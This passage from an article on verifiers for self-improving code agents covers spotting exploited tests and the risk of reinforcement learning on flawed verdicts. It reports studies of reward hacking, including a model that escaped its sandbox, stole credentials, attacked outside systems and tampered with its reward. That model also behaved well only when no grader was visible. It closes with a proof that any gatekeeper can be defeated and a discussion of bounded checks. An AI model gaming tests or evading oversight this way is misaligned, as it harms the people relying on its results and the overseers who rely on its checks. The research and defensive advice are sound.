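A sudden jump to a near-perfect score is a common sign of a gap in the verifier. An agent can also exploit a gap gradually, so the developer needs a second verifier that works differently and plays no part in selection. For a kernel, this could be a separate timing program, run on new inputs after every tenth accepted change. If the main score keeps rising while the second one stalls, the loop is probably fitting the main verifier's errors. The developer should then read the recent changes, repair the verifier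 and use it to judge every stored version again. The developer should also add the candidate that exposed the gap to the known bad candidates that the verifier must reject.

### What a model learns from flawed verdicts

When verdicts only select code, a developer can delete a candidate that passed by mistake. A mistaken pass is harder to undo when verdicts train the model through reinforcement learning, because the training makes rewarded attempts more likely in future. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. It cheats in 1% of them and always passes when it cheats, and 1% of its honest attempts succeed. About ten cheats and ten honest solutions then earn a reward, so the training encourages both about equally. If the task were harder and the model cheated just as often, cheating would earn a larger share of the rewards.

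*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small environment for studying how models cheat on tests, in which a model can change both its solution and the tests. Some models learned to exploit the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Others did so only if an earlier stage of training had included examples of cheating, but very few examples were enough.

A model that learns to exploit some verifiers can also exploit unfamiliar ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used others more often, whether or not they were asked to. Qwen models did so only when asked.

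Researchers disagree more about whether cheating on code leads to worse behavior elsewhere. In a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that discovered exploits while training on Anthropic's real coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute summarize that study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and report some of the same effect outside production environments.

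*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a model the size of Claude Opus, trained on 80 production environments that the researchers knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made an unauthorized attack in those tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons when a grader rewarded it.

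The model appeared well behaved when no grader was visible or when misbehaving couldn't earn a reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. They deliberately chose exploitable environments to represent a company that takes little care over its training. They conclude only tentatively that such training may have contributed to recent security incidents.

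In contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to exploit their environments without becoming severely misaligned. Those environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's, and the models had different earlier training, so either could explain the difference. Rewarding exploits fairly clearly makes a model exploit more, but how much misalignment this causes beyond the exploits seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

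Most of the loops described so far don't change the model's weights, so their own false accepts can't teach it to exploit flawed tests. But their developers use models that other companies trained on coding tasks with imperfect tests. NIST, the US standards institute, warns evaluators that models may have learned to exploit tasks during training. Anthropic reports that it has done more to repair and remove environments that reward misbehavior, and that the problem gets harder as models advance.

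A developer who trains on verdicts should try to break each verifier before using it, and read a sample of the rewarded attempts during training. The clearest sign of trouble is that a growing share of those attempts are exploits. The trouble may not show up elsewhere, since Qi and colleagues found that normal tests of behavior hardly revealed what was wrong with their model. Tests of the trained model therefore need a visible grader and a real opportunity to cheat. If the model fails them, the developer should go back to weights saved before the model trained in the faulty environment, because repairing the verifier doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

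### A candidate that defeats any gatekeeper

Better specifications and verifiers reduce all of these problems, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no verifier can be perfect if candidates may be arbitrary programs.

In their model, the incumbent *p* and the candidate *q* are programs, and *J* is the true quality of a program. They use the simplest possible measure. *J* is 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and it is 0 otherwise. A gatekeeper *V* reads both programs and must always stop with a verdict, where *V*(*p*, *q*) is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Two guarantees would make it perfect:

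- *Soundness*: it accepts *q* only if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).
- *Completeness*: it accepts *q* whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).

A sound gatekeeper makes no false accepts and a complete one makes no false rejects, for any pair of programs. Now take an incumbent with *J*(*p*) = 0, and a candidate that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict requires:

$$q(0)=1-V(p,q).$$

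If the gatekeeper accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gatekeeper isn't sound. If it rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gatekeeper isn't complete. Such a *q* always exists because a program can contain the gatekeeper's code and, by Kleene's recursion theorem, can also use its own code.

The same argument works for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program is better than another. It also defeats several ways around the problem:

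- A search procedure might only have to find one improvement whenever a generator of proposals contains one. It fails too, even if it can read the generator's code, because the generator can propose a program that depends on the procedure's choice.
- A gatekeeper that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time doesn't help. An ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict, and would then be perfect.
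- Hiding the gatekeeper's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

A gatekeeper can easily have one of the two guarantees, since rejecting every change is sound and accepting every change is complete. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine is also sound but more useful, because it accepts a change only when it can prove the change beneficial. Moser and colleagues show that any gatekeeper of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements.

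### Bounded checks and what they leave out

The guarantees hold again if the developer sets limits in advance. Suppose a program counts as successful only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps, and the gatekeeper checks at most *B* proposals. Suppose also that the generator must produce each proposal within a fixed time. The gatekeeper can then run each proposal for up to *T* steps and return the first one that beats the current program. It accepts only programs that are better by this bounded measure, and it finds an improvement if one is among the proposals.

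The gatekeeper now correctly rejects the contrary candidate. To find out the verdict, the candidate would have to run the gatekeeper, which takes more than *T* steps because the gatekeeper runs whole candidates for *T* steps each. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

The impossibility result matters little in practice for a code agent, because it concerns the worst case over all possible programs and almost every loop already has a time limit and a fixed budget. Moser and colleagues also say that their result doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gatekeepers. A verifier for sorting networks is unaffected because it has only a finite number of lists to try. A SAT solver's proof checker avoids the problem because it checks individual answers and doesn't have to decide how the solver will behave on every formula.

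The gap between the bounded score and true quality matters much more. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true one. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so its bounded score is 0. The first update speeds up one task enough to meet the limit and breaks another. The score rises to 1, although the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the program solves five tasks. The gatekeeper accepts each update because the bounded score did rise, so this can happen without a measurement error or any attempt to deceive it.

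The developer can detect this kind of drift by occasionally rerunning the incumbent and the original version with a much longer time limit, while keeping the short limit for everyday rounds. In the example, the original would then solve all ten tasks and the incumbent only five. The same method works for other test limits, such as input size or conversation length. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the agent adapts to the schedule of the longer tests, so it makes sense to hide that schedule from the agent.
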